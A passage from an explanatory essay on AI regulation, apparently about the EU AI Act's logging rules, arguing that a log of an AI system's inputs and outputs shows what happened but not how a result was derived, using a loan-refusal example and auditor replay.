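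#### A log is not a derivation

A log records what happened and when, while a derivation shows how a result follows from something else. The Act's most detailed logging rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could learn from such a log that the system matched a photo at noon, but not which features led to the match.

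In the loan example, a log might contain the application, the 10% defect rate, the estimate of 90 boxes and the refusal, all with exact times. This would prove that the model received the wrong rate before it produced the estimate, but not that it used the rate. Publishing a hash of the log, as in the commitment scheme for number-guessing games, could show that nobody changed the log later, but it still wouldn't prove that the model used the rate.

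A log can still make tracing possible. If it preserves the complete context, the model version and the settings, an auditor can change the 10% to 5%, run the model many times and compare the results. The old model version must also still be available, and any hidden reasoning must be usable in the new runs. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but doesn't explicitly require the complete context. A bank could therefore keep a log that satisfies the Act and still be unable to tell whether the wrong defect rate led to the refusal.
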